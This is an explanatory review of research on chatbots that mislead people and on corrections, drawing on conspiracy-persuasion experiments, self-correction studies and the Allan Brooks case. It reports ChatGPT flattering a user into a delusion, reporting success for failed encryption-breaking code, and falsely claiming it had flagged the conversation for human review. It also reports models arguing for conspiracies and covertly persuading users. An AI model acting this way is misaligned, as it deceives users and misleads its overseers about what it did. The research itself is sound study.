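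The correction can also be judged against the results for participants who heard only the case against their theory. They ended 12.1 points below their starting level, so someone who began at 50 would have finished at about 38. People who were misled and then corrected finished roughly six points higher. The difference could be a lasting effect of the false claims, as the continued influence effect would predict. It could also arise because the debunking chatbot tried to disprove the theory, while the correcting one concentrated on what the first chatbot had said.

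The final rating covered only the theory people had discussed. The misleading conversations had also slightly raised belief in conspiracies in general, but the researchers did not measure that belief, or trust in AI, again after the correction. A person could stop believing the theory and still trust chatbots more than before, although learning that a chatbot had lied might well undo that increase.

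### Admitting the lie and answering it

Everyone who received the correction got both the researchers' disclosure and the chatbot's rebuttal, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. In principle, learning that a chatbot invented its evidence should cancel that evidence and return belief to its starting level. Belief fell 5.8 points below that level, which suggests that the rebuttal also helped lower it. But disclosure alone could have caused the extra drop if people took the researchers' apology for promoting the theory as a sign that it was probably false.

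Studies of debriefing, the explanation researchers give participants at the end of an experiment, suggest that disclosure alone is often too weak. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed people misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in a group that saw unrelated content. Among people who read a standard debriefing before answering, it was still 8.4 points higher, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Standard debriefings worked better on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

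Clayton and colleagues then tried a debriefing that gave people a detailed fact-check and then had them tick a box affirming that they had seen false information. In two experiments, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The procedure closely resembles the one Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used and has the same weakness. The statement beside the tick box gave the right answer, so some people may simply have repeated it a moment later.

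*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* comes closer to separating the two ingredients. Its second experiment used an article on trickle-down economics that contained invented experts and statistics. Some participants read a warning about AI before the article, some read a 77-word debunking after it, and some read both.

| What people read besides the article | Reduction in reliance on it (d) | Any influence left? |
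|---|---|---|
| Warning about AI | 0.25 (not significant) | Yes |
| Debunking | 0.36 | Yes |
| Both | larger than either alone | None detected |

The warning and the debunking did not differ significantly in effect, and only the two together brought people back to about the level of those who had never read the article. One plausible reason is that a warning gives readers cause to doubt an argument but doesn't show them what is wrong with it, whereas the debunking does. But the warning came beforehand and was about AI in general, so it was weaker than being told that the chatbot you have just spoken to had instructions to mislead you.

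### From the survey to ordinary use

The correction arrived within minutes of the false claims, and no one measured belief again days later. A sleeper effect is therefore still possible, in which people remember a claim after they have forgotten the correction. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) offers some reassurance. The researchers showed readers of an Irish news site invented stories about the pandemic, such as a study in which coffee drinkers had milder symptoms, and then debriefed them in detail. A week later, 1,547 of them believed the stories less than they had at first. The researchers debriefed everyone for ethical reasons, so part of the decline could be ordinary forgetting.

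In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 at follow-up. If a planted conspiracy belief fades as quickly, much of the harm might disappear without any correction. But DebunkBot's effect lasted two months, so it would be unwise to assume that a chatbot's persuasion always wears off.

The participants' beliefs were also unusually easy to correct. They had picked a theory because they were undecided about it, and they had not defended it to friends or acted on it before the correction came. Someone who has stopped taking a medicine because of what a chatbot said also has to justify that decision, which makes the belief harder to give up.

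In the experiment, the researchers also had a full record of what the first chatbot had said and knew it was false. Ordinary users aren't told when a chatbot has misled them, so they may never learn that they need a correction, and another chatbot can't rebut a conversation it hasn't seen. A chatbot that corrects its own mistake has also just proved unreliable, and a belief built up over weeks may rest on many conversations instead of one.

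The same artificial conditions may exaggerate how easily chatbots mislead people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use in their daily lives. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

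The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single conversation. On a yes-or-no measure of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunities to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40 per cent of the people with a covertly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it.

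Few people talk to a chatbot about basic income unprompted, but someone curious about a conspiracy theory may well bring it up and keep asking, creating the opening that the covert chatbot lacked. The covert chatbot also made its point only in passing, at most once in a conversation. So Velez and colleagues provide good evidence that it is hard to plant a belief during an unrelated chat, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the user starts the discussion.

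### Telling the model to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues next tested whether changing the instructions could prevent the harm. In the third experiment, the standard GPT-4o still had to argue for or against the theory, but with only accurate and truthful arguments. The debunking effect was 11.2 points, about the same as before. The misleading effect was 4.8 points, roughly two-thirds smaller than in the first experiment.

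The instruction worked partly by changing what the model argued. In about 15 per cent of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model did not really promote it. It often began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points across this 15 per cent. Since belief rose by 4.8 points on average overall, it must have risen by about 8 points in the remaining conversations.

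An 8-point rise is about 40 per cent smaller than the original 13.6, but the paper reports a 58 per cent reduction for these conversations, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. Since 8 is nearly 60 per cent of 13.6, that figure may be the share of the effect that remained. Either way, the instruction protected people less when the model complied with the request than it did on average.

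A company could easily add the instruction to every conversation. It offers no protection if the person writing the instructions wants to mislead people, because that person can leave it out. But the result shows that GPT-4o could often identify its false claims, since it stopped using many of them when instructed to.

### Misleading people with true statements

A model limited to accurate claims could still increase belief in a false theory, because true statements can mislead. A landlord asked about damp might reply that a surveyor inspected the flat last year, and leave out what the surveyor found. Psychologists call this paltering, and *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort facts, draws on their research. A chatbot promoting the theory that NASA faked the Moon landings could truthfully say that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, without adding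 that good recordings of the broadcast survive.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI fact-checker from Perplexity score each factual claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). The table shows the average scores and how much belief rose in the highest-scoring quarter of misleading conversations.

| Version of GPT-4o | Accuracy when arguing against | Accuracy when arguing for | Rise in belief in the most accurate quarter |
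|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards largely removed | 79 | 70 | 13.4 |
| Standard | 89 | 77 | 9.7 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 91 | 90 | 8.2 |

Even the model allowed to lie mostly told the truth. Fewer than 20 per cent of its claims in favour of a theory scored below 40, and its most accurate conversations raised belief about as much as its average one, so lies were evidently not essential. However, the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more suggestive facts behind them, and some of the theories may have been partly true. If a person is unsure whether a company hid a defect, and the company did hide something, accurate evidence should raise their belief.

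Paltering makes correction harder. A fact-checker who checks each of the chatbot's claims will find nothing to flag, so a useful correction has to supply what the chatbot left out. This can work, since belief also fell considerably after the correction in the third experiment, where the chatbot had told few outright falsehoods. But the correcting chatbot had a transcript showing that the first one had been trying to mislead. An ordinary reader who checks three statements and finds them all true might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is reliable.

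Models may also learn to palter without any instruction. Companies often train them on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how much an assistant's misleading tactics harmed users' decisions in a marketplace task. Paltering lowered the measure of user benefit by 0.49 before this training and by 0.89 after it, which made it the most harmful of the tactics studied. The ratings of the misleading chatbot suggest how this might happen. Training that rewards whatever people find informative and agreeable could reward a chatbot for arguing the wrong side.

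### Models that refuse

The other safeguard is a model that refuses to promote the theory. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues compared four newer models, all with standard safeguards and instructions that allowed lying. Truth had no consistent advantage across the models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, also found large differences between companies. They measured how often a model tries to persuade when asked, whether or not it would convince anyone. In August 2025, the leading models they tested almost never refused to promote conspiracy theories. Early in 2026, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.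 Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to encourage serious violence.

Newer models sometimes refused harmful requests less often than older ones. On plainly harmful subjects, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 35 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro far more often, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90 per cent of these requests when set to reason briefly and about 25 per cent when set to reason at length, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic models stayed near zero at either setting. A refusal rate measured on one version of a model under particular settings is therefore a poor guide to the company's next release.

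A chatbot can also strengthen false beliefs without being asked to, in which case it has no request to refuse. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) studied people with misconceptions about money. A chatbot told to correct the misconception did so. When the chatbot discussed the misconception with no instruction to correct it or to mislead anyone, more people became entrenched in it than when they only wrote out their view (p = 0.038).

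## A chatbot that corrects its own mistake

In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the researchers admitted the deception, and then a new instance of the model rebutted what the first had said. When a chatbot misleads someone by accident, no researcher is there to reveal the error. The chatbot may retract the claim later in the conversation, or the person may learn the truth somewhere else. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared self-correction with two kinds of outside correction.

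### Drew, Dr Kerry and a web page

Sen and Lee recruited 120 people online to talk to a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk about food, Drew made a false claim about health. The study used two such claims, that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated their belief in the claim from 1 to 7 and had some more small talk. They then received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot presented as an expert and called Dr Kerry, or from a web page. Afterwards they rated Drew's trustworthiness and expertise, also from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

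| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

On a 0 to 100 scale, belief fell by 44 to 50 points, about three times as much as in the DebunkBot experiments. But few people care much whether spinach contains iron, and nobody had to give up a theory they had defended for years. The experiment also had no group that went uncorrected, so some of the fall could be ordinary drift, or participants could have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

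Sen and Lee detected no difference between the three corrections and conclude that they worked equally well, but the experiment could have missed a large difference. The published statistics imply that the main analyses covered 102 people, or about 34 in each group. By a rough calculation, the true difference between Drew and Dr Kerry could be anything from 11 belief points in Drew's favour to 18 in Dr Kerry's. For comparison, DebunkBot's whole effect was 12 to 17 points.

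### Taking back one's word

In principle, a retraction from the source of a claim should have an advantage over a denial from someone else. Suppose a woman is 30 per cent sure that a houseplant is safe for her cat. Her belief then rises to 80 per cent solely because a chatbot tells her the plant is safe. Her odds have gone from 0.43 to 4, so she has treated the chatbot's statement as evidence that multiplies the odds by about 9.3.

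The chatbot then tells her that it had confused two plants and has no information about this one. This removes her only reason for the increase, so her belief should return to 30 per cent. She doesn't need to work out how reliable the chatbot is. If she had trusted it less, and its statement had raised her belief only to 40 per cent, her belief should still return to 30 after the correction.

Now suppose that the chatbot stands by its answer and a neighbour tells her the plant is poisonous. How far her belief falls depends on how much weight she gives the neighbour's word. If it divides the odds by 4, they go from 4:1 to 1:1, and her belief falls only to 50 per cent. To return to 30 per cent, she would have to give the neighbour's word as much weight as the chatbot's.

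Withdrawing the claim can't by itself lower her belief that the plant is safe below 30 per cent, because it removes a reason to believe this but doesn't give her a reason to think the plant is poisonous. New evidence could lower it further. Suppose the chatbot also shows her a veterinary list of poisonous plants that includes hers, and she thinks a poisonous plant is ten times as likely as a safe one to be on it. Her odds that the plant is safe then fall from 0.43 to 0.043, and her belief falls to about 4 per cent.

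The argument assumes that she had no other support for the belief and that the withdrawal is sincere. If she has since read a forum post that supports the chatbot's original answer, she still has that evidence after the chatbot withdraws it. If a sycophantic chatbot takes back its answer only because she questioned it, she has learned little about the plant, since the chatbot might have abandoned a correct answer just as quickly.

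People don't always follow this logic. In the warehouse fire story, the investigator who passed on the reports of paint and gas later withdrew them, yet readers kept relying on them.

Sen and Lee's experiment doesn't test the argument, because the corrections gave evidence against the claim as well as withdrawing it. The researchers also chose common myths, which many participants had probably heard before the experiment. Drew could take back its own statement about spinach, but not what someone had learned from a parent or a cartoon. Participants first rated their belief after Drew had made the claim, so the ratings don't show how much of that belief came from Drew.

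The closest test involves a news organisation. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. Participants then saw a second feed containing a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from an outsider asking why news organisations had published such an unreliable source, both, or neither.

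Among people who saw neither the outsider's tweet nor the CBC's retraction, 63.3 per cent thought the claim was accurate. That fell to 53.2 per cent among those who saw the tweet and 19.0 per cent among those who saw the retraction. The retraction lowered belief more, as expected from the cat example, but the gap overstates the original source's advantage because the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the outsider only raised doubts. In a fairer comparison, the outsider would have stated just as firmly that the story was false.

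Seeing both messages corrected people's beliefs less than seeing the CBC's retraction alone. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the outsider's tweet diluted the retraction or confused readers. A vaguer criticism from someone else may not help when the original source has already plainly admitted the error.

### What an admission does to trust

People rated Drew about 0.8 points higher for trustworthiness and expertise when it corrected itself than when Dr Kerry or the web page corrected it (d of about 0.6). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and Sen and Lee take them to mean that only self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. But nobody rated Drew before the error, and every group learned of it, so self-correction may have preserved people's trust, increased it, or reduced it by less than the outside corrections did.

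After a self-correction, people had just heard Drew explain the evidence, ask for their reasoning and respond to it, while in the other groups Drew's last contribution on the subject was a mistake. Some of the higher rating for expertise may therefore come from hearing Drew explain something competently, and an explanation of a different topic might have had the same effect. Dr Kerry could also have made Drew look amateurish by comparison, but that can't be the main reason for the gap, since Drew's ratings were just as low when the correction came from a web page.

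Participants' comments suggest that honesty mattered too. Several took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that a small amount of misinformation "makes the bot feel more real". In the group that heard from Dr Kerry, by contrast, one person decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a lie. Another participant, who had received a self-correction, mistakenly thought that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so some of the trust that Drew kept rested on an ability it had not shown. This matters for whether such trust is worth preserving.

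Unlike Sen and Lee's experiment, Freitag and colleagues' included a group that saw no correction. Compared with that group, people who saw the CBC's retraction trusted the CBC 0.11 points less on a four-point scale. The outsider's tweet lowered trust by 0.06 points, a difference from the retraction that could be due to chance. Both losses were small compared with the retraction's effect on belief. So an organisation that admits an error can lose a little trust compared with one whose error nobody notices. This is compatible with Sen and Lee's result, because all their participants learned that Drew had been wrong.

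Scientists face a similar choice. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, had 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg. Without prompting, he either admitted that he now doubted one of his old findings or insisted that the study had no weaknesses. Readers rated his integrity and goodwill about 0.3 points higher on a six-point scale when he admitted doubts. The admission made no significant difference to how expert they thought he was or how credible they thought his future research would be. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, a science blogger who admitted an error seemed more honest but less expert. In those studies, admitting a problem improved how honest the speaker seemed more than how knowledgeable they seemed, whereas Drew did better on both.

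A second study found that most of the benefit came from how badly people reacted to a scientist who wasn't self-critical. Admitting a fault may therefore help a speaker less than refusing to admit one hurts them. The same could be true of Drew, which never acknowledged its mistake in the groups where someone else exposed it. Sen and Lee could have tested this with a fourth group, in which Dr Kerry corrected the claim and Drew then agreed.

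Dr Romberg's plans mattered more to readers than his doubts did. On a six-point scale, they rated the credibility of his future research at about 2.9 if he rejected reforms to his methods and about 4.2 if he intended to adopt some. Unlike a scientist, a chatbot that says it will be more careful usually can't change how it works, because a correction in one conversation doesn't normally retrain the model.

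### Does rapport help?

Sen and Lee also claim that people accept a chatbot's self-correction more readily if they feel close to it. They measured closeness partly by self-disclosure, which is how much people felt they had told Drew about themselves. When Drew corrected itself, people who reported more self-disclosure changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero when the correction came from Dr Kerry (−0.12) or the web page (−0.02). Sen and Lee conclude that rapport makes a correction more effective only when the correction comes from the chatbot that built the rapport.

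The idea is plausible, since people on Twitter accepted more corrections from friends than from strangers. But the correlation of 0.38 comes from about 33 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.64. Sen and Lee found it significantly stronger than the correlation in Dr Kerry's group (p = 0.045). The same test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the comparison with the web page, so that difference could more easily be due to chance.

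Another of their results looks much stronger but is probably an artefact. In the group that Drew corrected, a statistical model using four measures of the relationship explained 82.5 per cent of the variation in belief change. The published statistics are consistent with a regression without an intercept, where the percentage explained reflects the average fall in belief as well as the differences between people. Predicting the average fall of 2.79 points for everyone would score about 75 per cent on that measure.

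Another problem is that participants apparently rated their relationship with Drew after the correction, so a good correction could have created the rapport instead of benefiting from it. During the correction, the chatbot asked people to explain their reasoning and reflect on the evidence. Those who joined in would probably change their minds more and also feel that they had shared more with whoever was asking, which was Drew in one group and Dr Kerry in another. Changing one's mind would then correlate with self-disclosure to Drew only where Drew made the correction, even if the earlier small talk had no effect.

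Rapport might also have made Drew's false claim more convincing, leaving more belief for a correction to reduce, but that can't easily explain the pattern. Everyone heard the false claim from Drew, so the correlation should then have appeared in all three groups.

To test whether rapport helps, researchers would have to vary it. Some people could make small talk with Drew while others went straight to the health questions, and each person could then receive a correction from Drew or from someone else. In the existing experiment, everyone made small talk, and average liking for Drew was above 6 out of 7 in all three groups, so there was little variation to study. The conversation also took only about 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may react differently to hearing that it was wrong, perhaps with more patience or a stronger sense of betrayal.

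### Apologies from machines

Drew raised its error unprompted, but in practice the user often notices first and the chatbot then apologises. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) studied such apologies by having 162 people read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot got the time of a booking wrong, recommended careers based on a gender stereotype, or invented a reference to a research paper. After Alice objected, participants chose between two apologies, each followed by the same corrected answer.

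They generally preferred apologies that explained the cause of the error over a bare "I'm sorry". For the stereotype, they favoured an apology that recognised the harm. For the invented reference, they had no clear preference, and they were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer than after the booking error.

That caution was reasonable. In the explanatory version, the chatbot told Alice that it generated answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, then gave her another reference. If the explanation was true, it applied to the new reference too. An honest explanation of an error can therefore be a reason to trust the replacement less, unless the chatbot shows that it checked this time. Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apologies people liked, so their results don't show whether any of them would change a false belief.

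Experiments with robots suggest that even a vague admission helps. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm programmed to freeze, put a piece in the wrong place or fail to pick one up. After a failure, the robot either carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and, where possible, fixed it. People rated the robot as more trustworthy and intelligent when it acknowledged a failure, even if it couldn't say what the failure was.

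When a robot drops a puzzle piece in front of someone, that person knows about the mistake before the robot admits it. But a user may not notice that a chatbot has said something false about spinach, in which case the correction also reveals the error. The robot experiments are therefore more relevant to errors the user has already spotted, as in Alice's case.

Apologies also seem to become less effective with repetition. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their ability to restore trust as a robot's errors accumulated. Robots lost more trust when they broke a promise than when they used a simpler repair and then failed again. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a review that found these strategies had mixed results and did not return trust to its earlier level. Sen and Lee tested one error and one correction, so a chatbot that had to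 correct itself every day might not do nearly as well as Drew.

It is less clear whether a machine should accept the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which taking responsibility worked better than denial, while *When Robots Say No* cites one in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research that may partly reconcile these results, in which humanlike systems regained more trust by accepting blame and machinelike systems regained more by pointing to circumstances. But an explanation chosen because it restores trust could still be false.

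### When the error carries an AI label

People also read AI-written text on websites and social media, where no chatbot is present to correct itself. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* examined this situation in two experiments with a total of 1,223 people. A misleading article on trickle-down economics influenced readers whether it was labeled as written by an AI or a human. A warning about AI lowered general trust but did not remove the article's influence.

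The first experiment also tested ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice appeared after the article and did not change people's trust in AI or how they reasoned about the economy. A passage praising the accuracy of AI had no significant effect either. Readers may have known too little about economics to find the article's flaws for themselves.

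The debunking in the second experiment reduced the article's influence. It told readers that much of the evidence was incorrect and gave some standard criticisms of the theory, such as that it mainly benefits the wealthy, but it didn't answer all seven of the article's arguments. A reply to each one might have worked better, as detailed corrections usually do.

The debunking on its own did not significantly lower trust in AI-generated information. An outside correction therefore doesn't always damage trust in AI generally, even if it lowers trust in one chatbot, such as Drew. However, the two studies measured different things. Drew's users rated a character they had just chatted with, while the article's readers rated AI-generated information in general and had never chatted with the article's supposed author.

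## A false discovery built over weeks of conversation

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in May 2025, whereas Drew's users spent about 15 minutes with a chatbot that made one mistake about food or sleep. Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. The New York Times reconstructed the episode from his chat history in an August 2025 article, which DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then read the whole conversation and published an analysis, which Nolan (2025) described in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

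### From pi to national security

On 6 May, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about its digits. He had used the chatbot for recipes and personal advice for a couple of years and had come to trust it. The conversation drifted to physics, and Brooks remarked that existing methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, saw this as the point where the answers turned from mostly accurate to flattering.

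Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors. A model generates its next words based partly on what the conversation already contains, so once a transcript is full of claimed breakthroughs, another one fits better than advice to get some sleep.

ChatGPT told Brooks that their theory, which it called Chronoarithmics, could help with logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When he asked for proof, it wrote real computer programs to attack encryption. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success anyway. Because of that false result, Brooks felt he had a duty to warn people. He wrote to computer security professionals and to government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, using messages that ChatGPT drafted.

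He kept this up for 21 days, averaging about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He skipped meals, slept little and used more cannabis than usual.

### More than fifty reality checks

Brooks had doubts, and he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. On the first night, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had not finished high school, it listed people without degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. Later he asked whether they might be caught in a loop of shared hallucination, and ChatGPT told him that asking the question showed he was sane.

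ChatGPT would have reassured him whether or not the theory was sound, so by the Bayesian formula its answers should not have changed his belief. But someone who doesn't know this may count every answer as new evidence. If they start by giving the theory one chance in a thousand and treat each reassurance as doubling the odds, ten reassurances raise their belief to about 51 per cent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that sycophancy can have this effect even on a perfectly logical reasoner.

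The people around Brooks did not correct him either. When he sent an early screenshot to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, Louis replied that Brooks might be onto something. Louis and other friends were soon caught up in the story. Pasquetto and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty on WhatsApp, where the friends most likely to persuade someone often believe the same rumour.

Only one of the experts replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. The others' silence was a reason to doubt the theory, but ChatGPT explained it as a sign of how serious the findings were, and told Brooks that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

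The Times later showed the work to Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. He was not persuaded, and said it mixed the technical meanings of terms with their informal ones. A short note with this criticism in May might have ended the episode, but Brooks never received one.

### What Gemini had going for it

The lack of replies still puzzled Brooks, so he asked ChatGPT once more whether it had all been a hallucination. ChatGPT replied that the work was sound. He then described the project to Google's Gemini, which he used at his job. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that language models can produce convincing but false narratives. Stunned, Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which said after a long exchange that the discovery was not real.

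Gemini's correction does not seem to have come from its being a better or more honest model. The Times tested this by giving excerpts of the conversation, each under 20 messages long, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and having them write the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both answered much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat. A second chatbot could easily have agreed with him if he had pasted in part of the conversation instead of describing the project from scratch.

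The comparison is imperfect because Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini, and he asked it to assess a claim, whereas some of the test messages invited sympathy. But a larger study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), also found that conversation history matters. It replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, with the model under test writing its own reply to each user message. Another model judged whether each reply showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be conscious. The table gives some of the results.

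| Model that replied | Rate of delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| The chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The first row is a poor baseline because the researchers chose these conversations for their harmful replies. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the new run of GPT-4o is fairer and still shows a large improvement. But newer models were not always better, since the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3 per cent. With GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages of earlier conversation raised the rate by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved this way. Someone who asks a second chatbot for an opinion should therefore give it the claim without the conversation that produced it.

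A new chat with ChatGPT might still have been influenced by the user's earlier conversations, because its memory feature, which is on by default, lets it draw on them.

Gemini also had no earlier claims to retract. ChatGPT had told Brooks that he was a genius and sent him to warn the National Security Agency, so its next reply had to follow weeks of its own enthusiastic messages.

A third advantage was that Brooks had reason to take Gemini as seriously as ChatGPT. He couldn't check the mathematics himself, so he had relied on a machine that seemed to understand it. He could have dismissed a sceptical friend for not following the theory, but he could hardly dismiss another chatbot for that reason. Gemini also explained that he had been fooled by a language model's ability to produce plausible fiction. Like the gasoline-soaked rags in the warehouse experiment, this gave him another explanation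 for what he had seen, including the programs that seemed to work.

It is hard to tell how much each advantage mattered. Brooks had also begun to doubt the project again before he opened Gemini, and he wanted a qualified person to judge it. Gemini's response was the first clear outside verdict he received, so the case doesn't show that a chatbot was more persuasive than a mathematician would have been.

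### A confession with a new falsehood in it

ChatGPT was right to admit that the discovery was false, but the admission was weak evidence. By then Brooks was telling it that the whole thing was fake, so it may only have been agreeing with him again. Gemini's answer was stronger evidence because Brooks had not pushed it towards that conclusion.

Brooks then wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. ChatGPT falsely said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". According to Nolan, it repeatedly told Brooks, also falsely, that it had submitted several critical flags and marked the conversation for human review as a serious incident.

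When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT made some up. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that it claimed the conversation had automatically set off an internal moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. Adler explained in his analysis that ChatGPT couldn't start a human review. Futurism adds that it had no way to check whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything.

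Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet the claims were so insistent that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. When he asked, OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Brooks, who had never worked there, had much less chance of spotting the lie.

An AI system can therefore admit one error and still be wrong in the rest of its confession. Brooks could check ChatGPT's new statements about the mathematics by asking Gemini or a mathematician, but he couldn't check whether a report existed inside OpenAI. One participant in Sen and Lee's experiment assumed that Drew updated its sources after a mistake. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT itself claimed an ability it lacked, and its apparent honesty at the time might have made the claim more believable.

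The false promise could have done harm if Brooks had relied on it and stopped trying to reach the company, but he wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. The first replies were formulaic, but an agent later acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards". Adler judged the replies largely generic or misdirected, and some gave advice about personalisation settings. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

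### How other people got out

Brooks's case is well documented partly because he stopped believing in his discovery. He described his experience on Reddit, which led the Times to contact him. People who still believe in their discoveries have no reason to report having been misled, so published stories probably overrepresent people who stopped believing. One person's account, even if accurate, also can't show what usually changes people's minds.

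Other records suggest that outside evidence often meets resistance. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Their automated coding classified more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. One user, who believed that an AI was conscious, showed the chatbot articles and accounts from personal contacts that contradicted this belief. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

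In the experiments on human corrections, the original source usually doesn't respond after someone contradicts it. A chatbot can answer every objection a sister or a doctor raises, at length and at any hour. ChatGPT stopped defending the theory to Brooks only after he had changed his mind.

The largest collection of cases contains little information about recovery. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) coded 185 reports that affected people, relatives and friends submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group.

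| What the report described | Number of the 185 reports |
|---|---|
| Delusional beliefs | 102 |
| A chatbot confirming the person's beliefs | 59 |
| A chatbot challenging the person's beliefs | 3 |
| Admission to hospital | 39 |
| Symptoms that were still continuing | 30 |
| Recovery | 8 |

This does not imply a recovery rate of about 4 per cent, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask how the episode had ended, and most reports mention neither recovery nor continuing symptoms. The three challenges also can't show how often chatbots disagree, because the reports came from people who felt harmed and chose to write in, and they may have left such moments out.

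These samples are also not fully independent of one another or of Brooks. The Human Line Project supplied some of the chat logs and all 185 reports, and Brooks helped Moore, Anthis and colleagues find participants. The Human Line Project may still be a useful source of corrections. Michigan Public (2026) describes how affected people support one another, and someone who has been through the same experience could be a convincing in-group messenger, though this is untested.

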